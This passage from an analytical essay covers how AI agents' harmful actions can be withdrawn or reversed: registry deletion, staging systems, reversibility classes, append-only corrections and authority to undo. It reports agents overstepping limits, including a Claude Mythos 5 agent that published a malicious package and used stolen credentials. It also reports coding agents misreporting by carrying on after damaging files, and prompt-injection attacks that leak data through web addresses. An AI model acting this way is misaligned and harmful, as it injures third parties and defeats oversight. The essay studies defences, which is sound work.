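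These rules can't detect every dependent, because the registry can't see private applications. An old post on the npm blog describes a hypothetical consultancy that has used a package called superfoo in such applications for years. When the owner wants to remove superfoo, npm adds a warning instead of deleting it. The consultancy sees the warning and republishes the code as "coolfoo" so it can keep using it. The post presents this as a good outcome, but a fraudster could do the same with a package that an agent was trying to withdraw.

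When an owner can't or shouldn't delete a package, each registry offers something weaker:

| Registry | Alternative | New users | Existing users |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm | Deprecation | Can install it, but see a warning | Can install it, but see a warning |
| PyPI | Yanking | Installers skip it unless someone asks for that exact version | Can still install it if their project names that exact version |
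| crates.io | Yanking | Rust's package manager won't choose it | Can keep using it if their project has recorded that version |

*PEP 592* (Stufft, 2019) proposed yanking for Python as a way to "effectively delete a file" without breaking projects that depend on one exact version. According to *File Yanking* in the Python Packaging User Guide, yanking is intended to make installation fail, as though the file were gone, when a person tries to install the file now. Installation should still work when a computer is only repeating an instruction that someone gave it earlier.

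Yanking a package leaves its files available for download, according to Arch Linux's *cargo-yank* manual page. This protects existing users, which is sensible when the package has a bug. If the code helps a wrongdoer, however, he is likely to be an existing user, so yanking probably protects him too. According to the documentation for Rust's *cargo yank*, yanking also can't stop leaked credentials from spreading, and owners should revoke them immediately.

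npm's rule on dependents has the same weakness. A manager who wanted to keep an agent's package online could publish a second package that depended on it, and npm would then refuse to let the agent delete the first. The agent would have to persuade npm's staff that the package broke the registry's terms.

Even a successful deletion removes only the registry's own copy. In *Oh no! I accidentally published private data to the public registry!*, npm called such data "irreversibly public" because several thousand other registries kept copies of its packages. At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally included the key to Claude Code's source code in an npm package. A complete copy of the code soon appeared on GitHub, according to heise online's *Claude Code unintentionally open source* (2026). Anthropic quickly removed the package, but people had already made more than 40,000 copies of the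 code, according to *Inside Claude Code*.

Since May 2026, npm has also been able to hold a new version until a maintainer approves it (GitHub, *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm*, 2026). A version that nobody has downloaded is much easier to withdraw.

### Cleaning up after two AI agents

In July 2026, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). A maintainer refused to approve it, so it never became part of the software. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the institute stopped all test runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the first alert.

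That halted the agents, but accounts and other material were still on GitHub. One agent had left instructions for reusing them, and later agents in the same set of tests had already found and used them. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what was left and notify the users the model had interacted with, and it contacted other affected parties itself. It found no evidence of real-world harm. The clean-up was probably much easier because the maintainer had rejected the code. If the project had accepted and released it, somebody would have had to find everyone who installed that version.

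Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes another test, in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, believing the registry was part of a simulation. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One belonged to a security company, and the agent used credentials taken from it to get into more of the company's systems. Removing the package from PyPI prevented further installations, but it didn't cancel those credentials or clean the 15 systems.

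It is hard to be sure that an infected computer is clean. OSV's *MAL-2026-6415* (2026), a public warning about a different malicious package, tells anyone who installed that package to treat the computer as fully compromised and to use another computer to replace every password and key stored on it. It also says to remove the package, but with "no guarantee" that this will remove everything the package installed.

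An agent withdrawing harmful code should therefore delete its own copy and tell the registry and the people who installed the code. It should also keep a sample for investigators. A Python proposal to restrict deletions by package owners notes that incident responders need easy access to the malware.

### Published model weights

Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, are even harder to withdraw once published, because anyone who has downloaded them can run the model on their own computer without contacting the developer again. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers and offers the model over the internet can still switch it off or block a customer.

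The developer can take down its download page and ask other sites to remove their copies. It can also publish a safer version, but that doesn't replace the copies people have already downloaded. Users of an ordinary package often want the next version because it fixes bugs, but somebody using a model to write fraudulent invoices has no reason to switch to a version that refuses.

Any safeguards therefore have to be in the weights before publication, and they may not last. In October 2026, AISI reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked, but its effects didn't necessarily last after fine-tuning, which is further training that anyone with the weights can do.

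If an agent had published model weights for a wrongdoer, it could fully undo that help only by deleting them before he got a copy. The hosting site's download log might show whether he had downloaded them there, but not whether someone else had given him a copy.

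## Holding back irreversible actions until a task is checked

An agent can easily delete model weights before publishing them, but nobody can recall them once a wrongdoer has downloaded them. The rival bids and the $40,000 are likewise easy to hold back until the agent sends the email or makes the transfer. What an agent can undo once a problem is discovered therefore depends heavily on what its designers let it release before then.

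Engineers of fault-tolerant systems, which keep working when parts of them crash, faced a version of this problem decades ago. In *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues (2002) describe programs that exchange messages and save checkpoints. If one program crashes and restarts from a checkpoint, the others may have to return to earlier checkpoints too, because they may have received messages that the restarted program has no record of sending. The outside world, including cash dispensers like those in Gray's example, can't be rolled back.

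The survey calls this difficulty the output commit problem. Before a system sends anything to the outside world, it must make sure it can recover the state it was in when it sent it, whatever fails later. Suppose a bank's computer deducts $100 from an account, pays out the cash, and crashes before saving the deduction. After the restart, the customer has the $100 and the account still shows it. The computer therefore has to save the deduction before it pays out the cash, so the customer waits a little longer.

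This rule guards against crashes, so a system can follow it and still make a fraudulent payment, as long as it saves the details first. An agent that may discover wrongdoing needs a stricter rule, under which a person or system checks the whole task before the action is released. Preparing an action but holding it back until then is called staging. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) describes two options for effects that a system can't undo: withhold them until the state behind them is safely stored, or release them and compensate later.

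### Cordon's shadow copy and outbox

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, built a system that stages an agent's whole task. It sits between the agent and its tools and works like this:

1. When the agent changes or deletes a file, Cordon makes the change in a shadow copy. The agent sees its own changes there, while the real files stay as they were.
2. When the agent sends a message or calls an outside service, Cordon puts the action in an outbox.
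3. Cordon records which results the agent used to produce later ones. If the agent summarizes a file that contains a password, Cordon treats the summary as derived from the password, even if the password no longer appears in it.
4. Cordon checks the file changes, the outgoing actions and the links between them against the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy.
5. If the task passes, Cordon applies the changes to the real files and releases the actions. If it fails, Cordon discards both and keeps a record. It can also hold a single action for a person to approve.

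In symbols, the rule is

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, C) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

A task may commit only if it satisfies the constraints, its external effects are still in the outbox, and Cordon can still reverse its writes and deletions.

Checking the whole task matters because each step can look harmless on its own. In the paper's main example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarizes them, and prepares a message to the engineers on call. All three steps are routine, and only the link from the logs to the message shows that the message might leak the key.

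Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows, made by combining nine types of existing defense with five types of risk. They compared Cordon with an unprotected agent and with adapters that imitated the existing defenses, such as sandboxes and output filters.

| | Stopped in time | Noticed only afterwards | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected agent | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Imitations of existing defenses | 14 | 5 | 26 |
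| Cordon | 45 | 0 | 0 |

The workflows were built around risks that span several steps, the kind Cordon looks for. The perfect score shows that the design works as intended, but it doesn't predict how many real frauds Cordon would catch. On two benchmarks of ordinary tasks, the agent did about as well with Cordon as without it.

Cordon took a median of 4.17 milliseconds to discard staged file changes. Its whole recovery, including the failed step and a test of whether work could resume, took 179 milliseconds, and work could resume in all 15 trials. A simple Git restore took about 100 milliseconds but left a median of 73 differences behind, and work could not resume in any of 15 trials. With a Git reset and a clean-up command, work could resume in 12 of 15 trials. The other three failed because Git didn't restore a changed file permission.

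If the purchasing agent had staged its task this way, the payments and rival bids would still have been in the outbox when it discovered the fraud. It could have discarded them before they reached the shell company, which would have made that help wholly ineffective.

This works only if the task fails its check or is still open when the fraud is discovered. Cordon compares a task with the user's intent, and here the user is the manager, who intends the fraud, so the company's policy would need its own rule, such as requiring an independent record of who owns a new supplier. The manager also has to lose access to the outbox, because an unsent email containing both rival bids is as useful to him as a sent one. The system should move the email to where only investigators can read it.

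Cordon also can't stage actions it can't observe. It either blocks unsupported tools or records that they have crossed its boundary, and it isn't guaranteed to reverse their effects.

### Staging files only

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) describe a simpler system that stages only file changes. They first collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Of the reports that showed whether recovery was possible, 40% involved a loss that was at least partly permanent. Of those that described the agent's reaction, 68% involved an agent that carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. People tend to report bad experiences, so these figures don't show how common such accidents are.

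The YoloFS file system stages an agent's changes, keeping them separate until the user accepts them, and shows the agent what each command actually changed. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, but they were still staged, so the user had time to notice the damage and reject them.

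### Five classes of reversibility

A system that holds back only irreversible actions has to identify them in advance. Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes, and their conditions for exact restoration define the second class below. They also drafted a registry of 536 tools from 20 Model Context Protocol servers.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Act | 333 |
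| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the exact earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable state at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort; changes to access also belong here | Ask every time | 39 |
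| R4, irreversible | The action discloses information, destroys something for good, or has another effect that nobody can recall or compensate for | Never act without authorization | 115 |

More than half of the 203 tools that change anything are in R4. An action gets the class of its worst effect, and an unknown tool counts as R4. By contrast, RAC, the system that reverses an agent's log, treats a tool with no known compensation as harmless.

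The class can also depend on how the agent uses a tool. If the agent backs up a private file before editing it, the edit may move down to R1, but no backup can lower the class of a disclosure. Even closing a browser tab is hard to classify. When Waghmare and Sufi closed tabs containing unsaved text and reopened them, Chromium and Firefox restored text in plain text boxes, Safari didn't, and none of the three restored text in a rich-text editor.

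By these definitions, the purchasing agent could edit the supplier's file on its own after saving a copy. It would have to ask before issuing the access token, and it would need explicit authorization to send the bids or the instant transfer. The manager would presumably give that authorization.

Human checking of the registry has been weak. Sufi, one of the two authors, rated 148 of the tools. His ratings matched the draft for only 75 tools, and were higher for 67 and lower for 6. An AI system had proposed most of his ratings and he approved them in batches, so even the matches aren't independent confirmation. Some disagreements arose because the rules don't count incidental notifications as disclosure, while a reviewer might. Still, his ratings were higher than the draft far more often than lower, so the registry may overstate what people can undo.

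### Replaying recorded attacks

Waghmare and Sufi also applied their rules to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, to see where the rules would have made the agent pause for approval. Some runs contained attacks, which used planted text to try to make the agent do something harmful. The researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 successful attacks.

A simple rule based on whether an action reads or writes would have paused 18 of the 29. Their guard would have paused all 29, because it also asks for approval before an agent that has read data uses a tool that could send that data out. On 1,209 harmless runs, the guard would have asked for approval 1,904 times and the simple rule 1,895 times, about 1.6 times per run in both cases.

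All 11 extra catches came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak, since an agent can hide data in the address it requests. When Waghmare and Sufi counted web visits as ordinary reading, the guard caught 18 as well. They also left out 18 successful attacks that they couldn't tie to a single action. The replay counts only pauses, so stopping an attack would still have required somebody to refuse the request.

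### POLAR and the weakest step

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, go further and block actions that an agent couldn't reverse. Before the agent changes anything, POLAR searches a hand-written list of undo actions for a sequence π that would reverse the change. Each undo step u gets a score φ(u) between 0 and 1. An exact reversal scores close to 1, a compensation loses something for costs such as a cancellation fee, and an irreversible effect scores 0. The whole sequence is only as good as its weakest step:

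φ(π) = min φ(u), over all steps u in π

POLAR gives a sequence the score of its lowest-scoring step, so a sequence whose steps score 1, 0.855 and 0 scores 0. An average would be 0.62, which would hide that one step is impossible. POLAR blocks an action if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80. But the minimum doesn't add up losses, so ten cancellations that each score 0.81 pass just as a single one would, although the company would pay ten fees.

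Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on tau-squared-bench's airline, retail and telecom tasks. It raised the average task score in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and task type. On airline tasks, four models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two that scored highest without POLAR did worse. On retail tasks, five of the six did worse, and one model's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. On these tasks, POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers can have good reasons to request.

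Even the airline gains may have little to do with reversibility. In a separate test with one model, a version of POLAR that refused almost every change raised the score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. The scores also measure whether the agent completed its task, not how much harm POLAR prevented.

It is probably better to stage and check an action with a low reversibility score than to forbid it, since many irreversible actions are legitimate.

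### Doing the irreversible steps last

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, ask how well an agent can adapt when its user changes the instructions partway through a task. Their answer is that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". If a completed action conflicts with the new instructions, the consequences depend on its class:

- If the action changed nothing, there is nothing to undo.
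- If it is exactly reversible, the agent reverses it, usually at little cost.
- If it is only compensable, the agent has to pay for the compensation.
- If it is irreversible, the agent can't fully satisfy the new instructions.

A better model can't avoid the consequences once the agent has acted. The suggested remedies are to use reversible tools, set up compensation procedures, and postpone irreversible steps.

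One proposal for handling changes of plan is to go back to just before the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions. In 1,008 simulated runs comparing five methods, this produced work of about the same quality as starting again (3.07 against 3.17 out of 5) but discarded an average of only 0.78 completed steps, compared with 11.41 for starting again. An agent that discovers a fraud would probably keep much less of its work, because the conflict may go back to the first step.

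Their classes also work better for changes of plan than for fraud. They count a sent email as compensable because the sender can send a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi put any deliberate disclosure to outsiders in R4. R4 fits the rival bids better.

Zhai and colleagues measure how adaptable a task is by the share of its tools that change nothing or are exactly reversible. This ignores the order in which the agent uses them, which can matter just as much. Suppose a task has seven steps, three of them irreversible, and the agent is equally likely to discover wrongdoing after any of the seven. It will already have done the step in position p if the discovery comes after step p or later, which has a probability of (8 − p)/7. Adding these probabilities gives the average number of irreversible steps done by the time of discovery:

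- If the irreversible steps come first: (7 + 6 + 5)/7 = 18/7, or about 2.57.
- If they come last: (3 + 2 + 1)/7 = 6/7, or about 0.86.

Reordering the task therefore prevents 1.71 irreversible steps on average. With n steps, m of them irreversible, the saving is m(n − m)/n. It depends strongly on when the discovery happens:

| Discovery after step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
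| Irreversible steps done, if they come first | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Irreversible steps done, if they come last | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

In the purchasing task, the fund sale, the payments and the email are the hardest steps to reverse, and they come fourth, fifth and sixth. This gives an average of 9/7, or about 1.29. Deploying the approval script before the sale would reduce the average to 0.86. But the agent discovered the fraud after step 7, when the order no longer mattered, so only holding the actions back for longer would have helped.

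The calculation counts every irreversible step as equally harmful and assumes that the agent can choose the order freely. But the company may need the money from the fund sale before it can pay anyone. The order can also affect when the agent finds out about the manager. If it reads the ownership records first, it may find out before there is anything to undo.

### Delay

Staging slows work down. In Cordon's tests, approving every request raised the average task time from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds, or 22.7%. Rejecting risky actions reduced the average time by 7.5% because some tasks ended early. A manager in a meeting could take much longer to answer than in these tests, and waiting can cost money. If the fund's price falls from $50 to $49 while the sale is in the outbox, the company loses $1,000.

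A system can limit the delay by holding back only irreversible actions, which may be rare. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified only 0.8% of 998,481 sampled tool calls as irreversible. But if such calls were scattered at random, about 55% of tasks with 100 calls would include at least one. Nearly half of the sampled calls were for software engineering, and an agent that mainly pays suppliers and sends email would probably have a much higher share of irreversible calls.

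### Approval fatigue

People get tired of having to approve every action. Anthropic found that new Claude Code users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Growing trust may explain part of the increase, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may instead reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver. The study suggests that approval prompts show whether the user could recover from the action. Staging reduces the number of prompts because a person can review all the outgoing actions together at the end.

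A person who reviews an agent's actions may still approve ones they shouldn't. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved between 40.3% and 66.8% of prompts for actions that went beyond the agent's task, depending on how the permission system worked.

Better approval prompts seem to help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent builds a file from the raw invoices and asks to send "report.csv" to the auditor, whom the user has approved as a recipient. A prompt that shows only this request gives the user no reason to refuse. The researchers tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, who each made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

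| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

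Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The difference between the last two prompts could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, volunteers who were trying to enforce the user's restrictions approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. The manager in the purchasing case would approve everything, so even a good prompt wouldn't protect the company if only he saw it.

### When the agent needs an answer from outside

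An agent can't plan a trip if every booking request is waiting in an outbox, because it needs to know which flights have seats. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) solves this by running reversible actions immediately. It reserves the flight, hotel and car, and the agent receives the real confirmations. It holds back the confirmation email to the customer and tells the agent that the email is queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations and discards the email.

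Before releasing the held actions, Atomix seals the task so the agent can't add anything more. A developer can also attach a check at this point, which would be a natural place to look for fraud, though Atomix doesn't supply one.

In 500 trials where an email should not have gone out, Atomix sent none. A system that relied on compensations sent 400, and one with no protection sent all 500. In a parallel test, all the systems delivered the 500 valid emails. But when the experimenters deliberately misclassified the email, Atomix sent 300 of 500 invalid ones. Staging therefore depends on correct classification, and the doubts about Waghmare and Sufi's registry suggest that this is hard.

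Early contact works with a hotel because the hotel has a cancellation policy and a reason to honor it. A shell company might refuse to cancel anything. The contact itself can also do harm. If the purchasing agent asks the shell company to beat a rival's $92,000 price, it discloses the rival's bid. The agent could instead ask for a quotation without mentioning the rival and compare the prices internally.

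If a task has several irreversible actions, Atomix has to release them one after another, and a failure after the first leaves the task half done. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that the outside services would have to cooperate to prevent this. Since most won't cooperate, it makes sense to release the most dangerous action last, so that it can still be stopped if an earlier one fails.

### Wrongdoing discovered after release

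A check can't use evidence that nobody has yet. If the company's records still described the supplier as independent when the agent finished its work, the task could pass every check, and the system would send the money and the bids. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) calls one possible result "phantom compensation", in which a system compensates for an action but one of its outside consequences remains.

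After releasing an action, an agent can also be unsure what has happened, as it was when replies were lost in Li's tests. *Nexus* (2026) describes tests in which an agent's program stopped after an outside service had acted but before the result was recorded in the agent's log. One version of the software paused at that point instead of retrying automatically. An agent that discovers a fraud after such a crash should ask the bank about any payment still marked as pending, because discarding the outbox entry won't bring back money that has already been sent.

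Holding actions longer gives evidence more time to arrive. If the company had held all first payments to new suppliers until the next morning, the agent would have discovered the fraud before the $48,000 left the outbox. Railway's 48-hour wait before finalizing deletions works the same way.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how common fraud is and how quickly it is discovered. Suppose one new supplier in 1,000 is fraudulent, each fraud costs $48,000, and half of the frauds are discovered within a day. Holding every first payment for a day then saves an average of $24 per supplier (0.001 × 0.5 × $48,000), so the hold is worthwhile if it costs less than that. If most frauds are discovered only in the annual audit, a one-day hold saves almost nothing, and few honest suppliers would agree to wait a year.

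The company can limit the burden by holding only first payments and unusually large ones. A manager could get around this by having the shell company fill a few small, genuine orders first, so the company would also need to hold payments whenever a supplier's bank account or owner changes.

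## Who may carry out the undo, and on what evidence

The purchasing agent can probably suspend the shell company's token with one command, but it may not be entitled to. The agent works for the company, but its instructions and permissions came through the manager, who hasn't asked it to undo anything. An undo is also a new action, which may cut off a supplier who turns out to be honest or commit $51,500 to buying back fund units.

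The agent has four main options:

| Option | What happens to the earlier help | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and leave everything in place | It keeps working | The fraud goes on without the agent |
| Tell somebody with authority | It keeps working until that person acts | Nobody reads the message in time |
| Prepare the compensations for a person to run | It keeps working until that person acts, which may take only minutes | The prepared steps go out of date |
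| Run the compensations itself | It ends, as far as anyone can end it | The agent is wrong, or had no right to act |

The agent needs to know whom to tell. Telling the manager, who is the obvious contact, would give him time to alter records and move money. The company should therefore name a second contact outside his department, such as internal audit, before the agent starts work.

The agent's message should list the seven steps, what it found and where. It should also give the deadlines: the script runs every few minutes, a payment batch leaves tonight, the tender closes tomorrow, and the token has 21 hours left. If the agent attaches the compensations, the auditor can run each one as soon as she decides to. She may not open the message for two hours, so each compensation should first check for later changes, as a careful restore of the supplier's file would.

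### Reasons to act and reasons to wait

If an agent stops without telling anyone, the effects of its help remain in place, as they did when Formella walked out to the parking lot. The agent may also be the only party able to list all seven steps. An auditor starting from scratch could need a day to find the approval script, which would keep approving invoices until then.

But the agent may draw the wrong conclusion from correct facts. Perhaps the manager does own the supplier, but the directors know and approved the purchase. Or the owner may be somebody else with the same name.

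Somebody may also be deceiving the agent. A rival who wants the furniture contract could plant a document that names the manager as the supplier's owner. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives text from web pages and tools no authority by default, so a model should normally ignore any orders it finds there. But if the agent cuts off suppliers whenever it sees evidence of fraud, the rival can trigger the cutoff with a false fact instead of an order.

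Even when an agent correctly suspects fraud, its response can be unsafe. It may take actions that nobody with authority would have allowed, and it may destroy evidence of the fraud.

### Correcting records without erasing them

Accountants solved much of the evidence problem long before computers. Gray described their rule as "one never alters the books". If a clerk makes an error, she marks it and adds a new entry that offsets it, so the books remain a complete history of the business. Early computer systems similarly wrote each day's records to a new tape and kept the old one. Disks made it easy to overwrite a single record, and most designers chose that faster method.

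Suppose the purchasing agent restores the vendor database to its state just before step 2. The shell company's entry disappears, along with its creation time and the order that led to it. The payment records now show $48,000 going to a supplier missing from the vendor database. An investigator would find it harder to prove that the manager set this up, and the manager could blame the agent for all of it.

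With an append-only reversal, the agent adds a new entry and leaves the old ones alone:

| Time | Status of the supplier | Entered by | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:25 | Active | Purchasing agent | Manager's order |
| 12:30 | Suspended | Purchasing agent | Ownership record names the manager |
| 14:00 | Closed | Internal audit | Ownership confirmed, no approval on file |

The entry at 12:30 can stop payments as effectively as a deletion. If the auditor had found that the directors approved the purchase, she would have entered "active" at 14:00, and the supplier would have lost an hour and a half. The method therefore preserves proof and limits the damage from a mistaken undo.

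Gray also described databases that work this way throughout. They store each value with the period for which it was current:

⟨V0, [T0, T1)⟩, ⟨V1, [T1, T2)⟩, ⟨V2, [T2, ∗)⟩

V0 was current from T0 until T1, when V1 replaced it, and V2 is current now. In the computer scientist Dave Reed's version, the system aborts a transaction that tries to rewrite an earlier period. If the supplier's file worked like this, an investigator could look up which bank account number was current when the agent sent the $40,000, even after the agent had corrected the number. An earlier proposal by Davies and Bjork also recorded which transactions had used each value, so that a correction could reach all of them. Gray reported that the expected slowness deterred most people, and that the records of which transactions had used which values grew exponentially.

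A complete history also keeps material that could do more harm, such as the rival bids, so the company has to restrict who can read it. The company must also prevent the manager from editing it. If the agent has permission, it should save a copy of the relevant records before its first compensating action, in a place where neither it nor the manager can change them. The copy should include the agent's conversation, because that contains the manager's orders.

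### When an undo pays

How sure should the agent be before it acts? Let p be the probability that its suspicion is right. This means the probability of wrongdoing, which may be well below the probability that the manager owns the supplier. If the undo saves B when the suspicion is right and costs H when it is wrong, its expected gain is

pB − (1 − p)H

which is positive when

p > H/(B + H)

Suppose the shell company could use the token to take another $40,000, while suspending an honest supplier's token would cost $500 in delayed orders. Suspension is then worthwhile if the probability of fraud is above 500/40,500, or about 1.2%. Suppose also that deleting the vendor's records would prevent $5,000 of further losses, but that losing an honest supplier's order history and agreed terms would cost the company $20,000 to put right. Deletion is then worthwhile only if the probability of fraud is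 above 80%.

| Action | B | H | Pays when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the token | $40,000 | $500 | 1.2% |
| Suspend the vendor entry | $5,000 | $500 | 9.1% |
| Delete the vendor's records | $5,000 | $20,000 | 80% |

If suspending the vendor entry prevents the same $5,000 as deleting it, the agent has no reason to delete anything.

To estimate p, the agent has to consider how often its evidence is wrong. Suppose one new supplier in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a check of ownership records flags that supplier and nine honest ones. A flagged supplier then has a 10% chance of being fraudulent. If the agent suspends the tokens of all ten, it saves $40,000 and costs the nine honest suppliers a total of $4,500. If it deletes their records, it saves $5,000 and does $180,000 of damage.

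The formula compares acting with doing nothing, but the agent can also ask a person first. If the person always reaches the right answer, asking avoids the $4,500, so it is better than immediate suspension as long as the fraudulent supplier takes less than $4,500 during the wait. The supplier will probably take less than that if an auditor answers within ten minutes, but may not if the answer comes on Monday. For deletion, asking is better however long it takes, because the most the company can lose by waiting is $5,000.

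### Why good odds aren't permission

An accounts clerk who is 90% sure of a fraud still isn't allowed to log in as the finance director to stop a payment, even if the expected saving is large. The director has the authority to decide which risks the company takes, and the clerk would be taking that decision away from her.

The costs and benefits also fall on different people. In the example, the purchasing company gains the $40,000 and nine honest suppliers lose the $4,500. The company can ask suppliers to accept this risk in advance, with a contract term that lets it suspend access for a day while it investigates an alarm, but the agent can't accept it on their behalf.

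The value of p, the chance of fraud, is the agent's own estimate. If a rival's forged document convinces the agent that p is 95%, then by the formula it should delete an honest supplier's records. If the threshold for suspending a token is low, anyone who can raise a 2% suspicion about a competitor can get that competitor's token suspended, and some people will do this on purpose once they know it works.

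So the calculation is more useful to the company than to the agent. The company can use it to choose which reversals to authorize before anything goes wrong. Suspending a token is a good candidate because it causes little disruption and is easy to reverse.

### Permission that includes the undo

In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) proposes building the authority to undo an action into the original permission. In this design, a separate program checks an agent's plans and actions against company policy, and the company's network, identity, device and data controls enforce the program's decisions. A policy that authorizes an action under some condition also "implicitly authorizes the compensation" if the condition later becomes false.

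Suppose the policy lets the agent add a supplier provided the supplier is independent of the person placing the order. If the supplier turns out not to be independent, the same policy lets somebody deactivate the entry without asking the manager. This seems fair, since whoever accepted the risk of adding suppliers on that condition could expect to remove some later.

The policy should refer to a condition that somebody finds to be false, rather than one that "became" false, because the manager owned the supplier from the start and it was never independent. The policy should also name who makes the finding. In Tallam's architecture, the checking program orders a rollback, so the agent's suspicion wouldn't be enough by itself. The program can also escalate the decision to a person, a more authorized agent or an outside workflow. In the purchasing case, that person must not be the manager.

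Another part of the same architecture could block the undo. Tallam treats authority as a chain, here from the company to the manager to the agent, and lets the agent use only permissions that everyone in the chain holds:

K\* = K(company) ∩ K(manager) ∩ K(agent)

This stops an agent from gaining power through delegation. It also means that if the manager may add suppliers but not suspend them, the agent can't suspend them either, even if the policy implies that it can. Every permission also expires, and a delegated one can't outlast the permission it came from. If the manager's authority over this purchase ran for two hours, the agent's authority to compensate would have lapsed an hour before it discovered the fraud. The company would have to grant the undo permission directly, outside the manager's chain of delegation, and make it last longer than the permission to act.

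An implied permission also needs a spending limit. The agent had authority to sell 1,000 fund units for $50,000, but that doesn't mean it may spend $51,500 to buy them back. The permission also wouldn't cover ending a supply contract that the manager signed himself. That is a job for the company's lawyers, and Gray counted legal redress among the ways of adjusting a bad transaction.

Tallam requires explicit authorization for actions that have no compensating action, such as sending an email, much as Waghmare and Sufi do. But authorization to send the rival bids wouldn't include permission to warn the rivals afterwards. That would need a separate rule.

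The architecture also keeps a sealed record of each decision, including the chain of authority and the policy behind it. Later changes to the record are detectable, which would help the company show that the order came from the manager. Tallam tested the core of the checking program and argues for the rest of the design without formal proofs, but has not yet tested the full system with a working agent.

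### What OpenAI permits its models to do

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI told its models not to act "as an enforcer of laws or morality", and gave whistleblowing and vigilantism as examples. A model also had to stay within the scope it had agreed with the user, even if going further seemed to be in the user's interest. If it needed more scope, it had to ask. Under these rules, the purchasing agent could refuse further help with the fraud, but it couldn't reverse transactions on its own initiative.

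However, the agent could have prepared for a reversal. The same version asked models to prefer actions they could easily reverse and to consider backing up data before irreversible ones. It also suggested that they document what they had done and how to reverse it. When an agent that had followed this advice discovered the fraud, it would already have most of what an auditor needs.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models should use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, "while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), describes a new rule on oversight that no user or developer can override. According to the report, a model's judgment may be wrong even when the model is confident, and it doesn't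 take precedence over the legitimate decisions of the people in charge. The model must obey authorized orders to pause or stop, must not hide relevant information, and should raise concerns through legitimate channels where they exist. The rule is mainly about keeping AI systems under human control, so it is unclear how far it covers a manager's fraud.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new version with the previous one. He writes that a model may encourage a person to reconsider, but may not treat its prediction of what the person will eventually decide as a decision already made. OpenAI applies the same approach to developers' instructions. The purchasing agent therefore can't justify revoking the token by arguing that the company would surely want it. It also can't ask another agent to revoke the token, because models may not get around a restriction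 by delegating.

日本時事新聞 also reports that a model needs explicit, specific permission for side effects that harm other people beyond what social norms allow, or that burden the user well beyond what the request implies. Implied permission to compensate, as in Tallam's proposal, might not be specific enough to let the model cut off a supplier. The company can remove the doubt by listing the permitted reversal next to each permitted action.

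OpenAI used to let no one override its rule on side effects, but a user can now relax it with an explicit instruction. Mowshowitz regrets the change. In the purchasing case, the manager is the user who can relax the rule.

OpenAI ranks a developer's instructions above a user's. If the company set up the agent and the manager only gives it tasks, the company can include instructions that the manager can't cancel. They could state who receives reports of fraud and who may order the agent to stop an undo. Without the second instruction, the manager could order the agent to stop halfway, and the rule on oversight might require it to obey. If the manager set up the agent himself, the company has no higher-ranking instructions to protect it and has to rely on controls outside the agent.

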